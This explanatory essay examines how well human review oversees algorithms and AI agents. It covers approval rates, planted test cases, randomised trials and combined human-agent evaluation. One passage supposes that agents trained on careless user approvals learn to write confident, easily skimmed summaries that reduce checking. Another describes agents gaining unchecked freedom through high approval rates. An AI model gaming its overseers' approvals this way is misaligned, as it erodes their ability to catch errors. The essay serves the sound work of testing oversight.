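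### Whether people can do what the rules require

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate. An agency can defend a doubtful risk score by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that before the public or its representatives approve an algorithm, the agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

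People do sometimes correct machines, as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did using information that the software lacked. Their success shows that oversight can work, but Green's argument depends only on the claim that we can't assume it will.

A second reply is to accept that individual overseers are unreliable and design institutions that compensate for this. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI*, borrows safeguards from democratic government, such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. These may help, but an organisation would still have to check whether they did.

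Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that correcting errors is only one role people play in these systems. A person can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the affected person with dignity. A review could therefore be worth having even if it never improved accuracy. However, an organisation that keeps reviewers for these other reasons should not present them as protection against the software's mistakes.

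#### Agents and their overseers

Green wrote about government algorithms, but in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that AI agents make the problem worse, because overseeing them weakens the skills that oversight requires. An agent's user has to follow a long plan, judge each step and anticipate side effects, usually while doing other work. As the agent does more, the user gets less practice and loses track of what is happening. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

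Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them, agents could learn from careless approvals to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users would then check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, but a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. The second is that better explanations will help, but a tired user may not read them closely, and a wrong explanation can mislead. The third is that better-aligned agents will need no overseers. They reply that no one has demonstrated this, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could reward the wrong behaviour.

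The evidence that people approve agents' requests carelessly is stronger than the evidence that reviewing damages their abilities. Some of the research in the paper concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and the feedback loop is a prediction. Selective review should reduce fatigue because people receive fewer requests, but a radiologist who reads only deferred scans gets less practice on ordinary ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, which would help them stay in practice.

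### Why common measures mislead

Green's demand for evidence is hard to meet in practice because the most obvious measures of review reveal little about its value. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess the effective oversight that Article 14 requires.

Overall accuracy is one such measure. Suppose software handles 10,000 cases, of which 800 are close calls. It is right on 95% of the other 9,200 but only 55% of the close calls. Reviewers then take over the close calls and get 65% of them right.

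| | Other cases right | Close calls right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 8,740 | 440 | 91.8% |
| With review of close calls | 8,740 | 520 | 92.6% |

Close calls make up 8% of the cases, so a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy on them adds only 0.8 points overall. If the software's accuracy on the other cases slipped from 95% to 94.1% in the same period, overall accuracy would not rise, and a manager might conclude that the reviewers were useless.

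The small difference is also hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the organisation would need about 17,600 cases with review and as many without. If it compared only close calls, about 370 in each group would be enough. The improvement among close calls is more useful for deciding whether to keep the reviewers. Here 800 reviews produce 80 more right answers, so at £2 a review, each extra right answer costs £20.

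#### The override rate

Many organisations count how often reviewers change the software's answer. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it. The 97% approval rate that Anthropic found in Claude Code could have meant either. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands, most testers let them through, which pointed to a lack of checking.

A high rate is no more informative. The software in the example gets 360 of the 800 close calls wrong. Three reviewers could handle them like this:

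| Reviewer | Answers changed | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 (40%) | 200 | 120 | 520 |
| B | 100 (12.5%) | 90 | 10 | 520 |
| C | 320 (40%) | 160 | 160 | 440 |

A and B are equally accurate, although A changes more than three times as many answers. A and C change the same number, but only A improves the result. The organisation can't learn anything from the rate of changes unless it knows which changes were corrections.

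When two options are truly equal, a reviewer can't improve on the AI's choice, because there is no error to correct. A manager who overrides the software on half of 100 perfectly tied job candidates will hire people just as good, on average, as one who never overrides it. The overrides show that the first manager has the power to disagree, which may matter legally, but they are not evidence of better judgment.

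Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review time and overrides together. If approvals stay level while reviews get shorter, or if reviews don't get longer as an agent's work becomes more complex, the reviewer may have stopped paying attention. But the reviewer may also have learned to work faster, and long reviews of near-ties can be wasteful. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a case open without working on it.

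These measures become risky when they determine how much freedom an agent gets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. If a high approval rate counts as evidence of reliability, an agent with inattentive users will gain more freedom to act unchecked.

### Testing what reviewers add

A better test measures accuracy within the deferral band and compares the live arrangement with two alternatives. For cases with right answers, it could run as follows:

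1. The organisation collects past close calls whose right answers are now known, for example from later scans, and that its reviewers have not seen.
2. It records what the software would have decided alone.
3. It randomly gives each case either to a reviewer who sees the software's suggestion or to one who does not. Both get the same evidence and the same amount of time.
4. It compares the three rates of right answers, or the three total costs if one kind of error does more harm.

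The comparison can show why a review is or isn't working:

| Software alone | Reviewer without suggestion | Reviewer with suggestion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 65% | Reviewers use the suggestion well |
| 55% | 68% | 65% | Review helps, but the suggestion gets in the way |
| 55% | 65% | 56% | Reviewers have the skill but mostly follow the software |
| 55% | 54% | 55% | Review does not improve accuracy |

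Without the middle column, an organisation might replace the reviewers in the third row when it only needed to hide the AI's suggestion from them. But small differences take many cases to confirm, about 3,900 in each group for the three-point gap in the second row.

If the organisation keeps only past cases on which a panel of experts agreed, it removes the closest calls. A later fact, such as a biopsy result, is a better standard than the judgement of a panel that has the same evidence as the reviewer.

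#### Planted cases

Reviewers may try harder in a special test on past cases than in their normal work. An organisation can also mix cases with known answers into the normal queue. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

A planted case with an absurd error tests only whether the reviewer is paying attention. To test judgment, the case must look like a real close call, such as an old scan from a patient whose cancer appeared a year later. In some planted cases the AI's suggestion should be correct, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Planted cases should also be rare, because reviewers who see an error every ten minutes will be more alert than usual.

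A handful of planted cases cannot show how good one reviewer is. Someone who catches eight out of ten planted errors could have a true rate between about 44% and 97%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. The organisation must also make sure that no planted error takes effect, so that nobody loses money if, for example, a reviewer approves a fake refusal of benefits.

#### Changing the suggestion or the order

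A tester can find out whether reviewers follow the software by showing different reviewers the same case with opposite suggestions, as Fysh and Bindemann did with pairs of faces. Suppose reviewers choose option A 70% of the time when the software recommends A, but only 40% when it recommends B. Because the evidence is identical, the 30-percentage-point difference comes from the suggestion.

An organisation can test for position effects in the same way, by swapping the order of the options. Both tests should use past or invented cases, because a false suggestion in a live case could harm the patient. The organisation should tell its reviewers in advance that it runs such tests.

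These tests work even when neither option is better. Following the software on a true tie doesn't make the outcome worse, but it means the reviewer is adding no independent judgment. An organisation that pays for reviews to get that judgment should know it isn't getting it.

#### Repeating the review

When a case has no right answer, an organisation can measure reviewers' consistency instead of their accuracy. It can give a reviewer the same case again a few weeks later, without the details that would identify it, or give it to a second reviewer who does not know the first one's choice.

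The raw rate of agreement can mislead because some verdicts agree by chance. If a reviewer chooses at random and picks the programmer over the manager half the time, two verdicts will agree in 50% of cases. If the reviewer still chooses at random but picks the programmer 90% of the time, they will agree in 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. Observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 when chance agreement is 50%, but only about 0.17 when it is 82%.

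Low consistency is a bad sign if the organisation has decided what it values. If it lets each reviewer decide what to value, disagreement between reviewers may be legitimate, although applicants could fairly object that the result depended on who read their file. High consistency doesn't prove quality, since a reviewer who always prefers people from one university will be consistent. Changing irrelevant details in the repeated files can expose some of these preferences.

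### When only one result is visible

Every test of accuracy needs known right answers, but many organisations see the result of only the option they chose. An employer that hires a programmer over a manager does not learn how the manager would have performed.

Suppose a lender's reviewer approves 400 of 800 close applications, and 90% of those borrowers repay. If 90% of the rejected applicants would also have repaid, the reviewer did no better than random selection. If only 60% of them would have repaid, the reviewer did much better than random selection. The lender can't tell from its records which is true, because they only show repayment by approved applicants.

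Random assignment avoids this problem. The lender can randomly send half of the close applications to a reviewer and let the software decide the other half. The two groups are then alike on average, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce comes from how the lender made the decisions.

Suppose a lender earns £200 from a repaid loan, loses £1,000 on a default and earns nothing from a rejection. The software and the reviewer each decide a separate group of 400 applications and approve 200. If 84% of the software's borrowers repay, its group earns £1,600. If 90% of the reviewer's borrowers repay, that group earns £16,000, or £36 more per application. The lender can see that the review is worth far more than a £2 fee without knowing whether any rejected applicant would have repaid. A real trial would need more applications to rule out luck, and this calculation leaves out the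 harm to applicants who are wrongly rejected.

The trial shows which decision-maker does better, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. To train a deferral rule, a lender also needs that information, and can get it only by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

#### Why close calls are cheap to randomise

Randomising the choice itself loses little when the options are close in expected value. If the shipping company expects carrier A to save £1 on each consignment, choosing the carrier by coin toss for 400 consignments costs about £200, compared with £4,000 if the expected saving is £20 each. The lotteries that some philosophers favour for fairness could therefore also produce the evidence an organisation needs to improve its decisions.

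However, the £1 estimate may be wrong, and individual losses can be large even when the average cost is low. One late parcel might contain a part that a factory needs to keep running. An experiment should start small and stop if one option is clearly worse.

#### Limits on experiments with people

A near-tie in a system's scores is not enough to justify choosing a patient's treatment at random. Medical ethicists usually require equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. A doctor who has a good reason to prefer one treatment should not ignore that reason just because the scores are close. If the treatments offer different benefits, such as a longer life or a more comfortable one, the patient should choose. Serious or irreversible risks require informed consent and independent ethical approval.

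The law also restricts designs in which software alone assesses some applicants, because those applicants would receive solely automated decisions. An employer can avoid this by giving every applicant a human review and randomising its form, for example by showing the software's suggestion to only half of the reviewers. This would show whether the suggestion helps, but not how well the software would do alone.

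### Testing the people and the system together

An organisation ultimately needs to know how well the software, the deferral rule and the reviewers perform together. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this. They run an AI agent on a set of cases, search for the cheapest review policy that reaches a chosen success rate, then test that policy unchanged on cases not used in the search. The combined system passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the target.

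The study tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent answered the questions and stated its confidence, and clinicians would review the low-confidence answers. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Choosing Sonnet 5 would therefore save 960 reviews per 10,000 questions, a difference that a company would miss if it compared only the agents' accuracy without review.

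As in the 10,000-case example, overall reliability equals the share of cases the system decides multiplied by its accuracy on them, plus the share it defers multiplied by the reviewers' accuracy on those. If the system decides 92% of cases with 95% accuracy and reviewers decide the other 8% with 65% accuracy, overall reliability is 92.6%.

The number of test cases also matters, as it does in the guarantees for language-model judges. A result of 92.6% on 10,000 cases would pass a target of 92%, but the same result on 1,000 cases would not. Chatrath and colleagues do not allow a team to adjust a failed policy and test it again on the same cases, because the policy could then pass by luck.

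The method's weak point is that it lets a team assume the reviewers' accuracy when no measurement exists, and the clinical study relied on such an assumption. In the 10,000-case example, the software is right on 95% of the cases that are not close calls. A designer who assumed that reviewers were equally accurate on the close calls would predict an overall reliability of 95%, but the real figure would be 92.6%.

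Chatrath and colleagues make this assumption visible by calculating the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the arrangement would still pass. If we ignore the margin for chance, reviewers in the example must be right on 57.5% of the close calls to reach 92% overall and on 70% to reach 93%. An organisation can use past and planted cases to check whether its reviewers are that accurate before it relies on the policy. It can also add a limit on severe errors, such as missed disease in breast screening.

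Testing is harder when people intervene in the middle of a task. If a clinician reviews only finished answers, a team can save the answers once and calculate what would happen under many deferral bands. But if a programming agent stops to ask which of two designs to use, the reply changes what it does afterwards. The team then has to run or simulate the task again under each review policy, including the person's replies.
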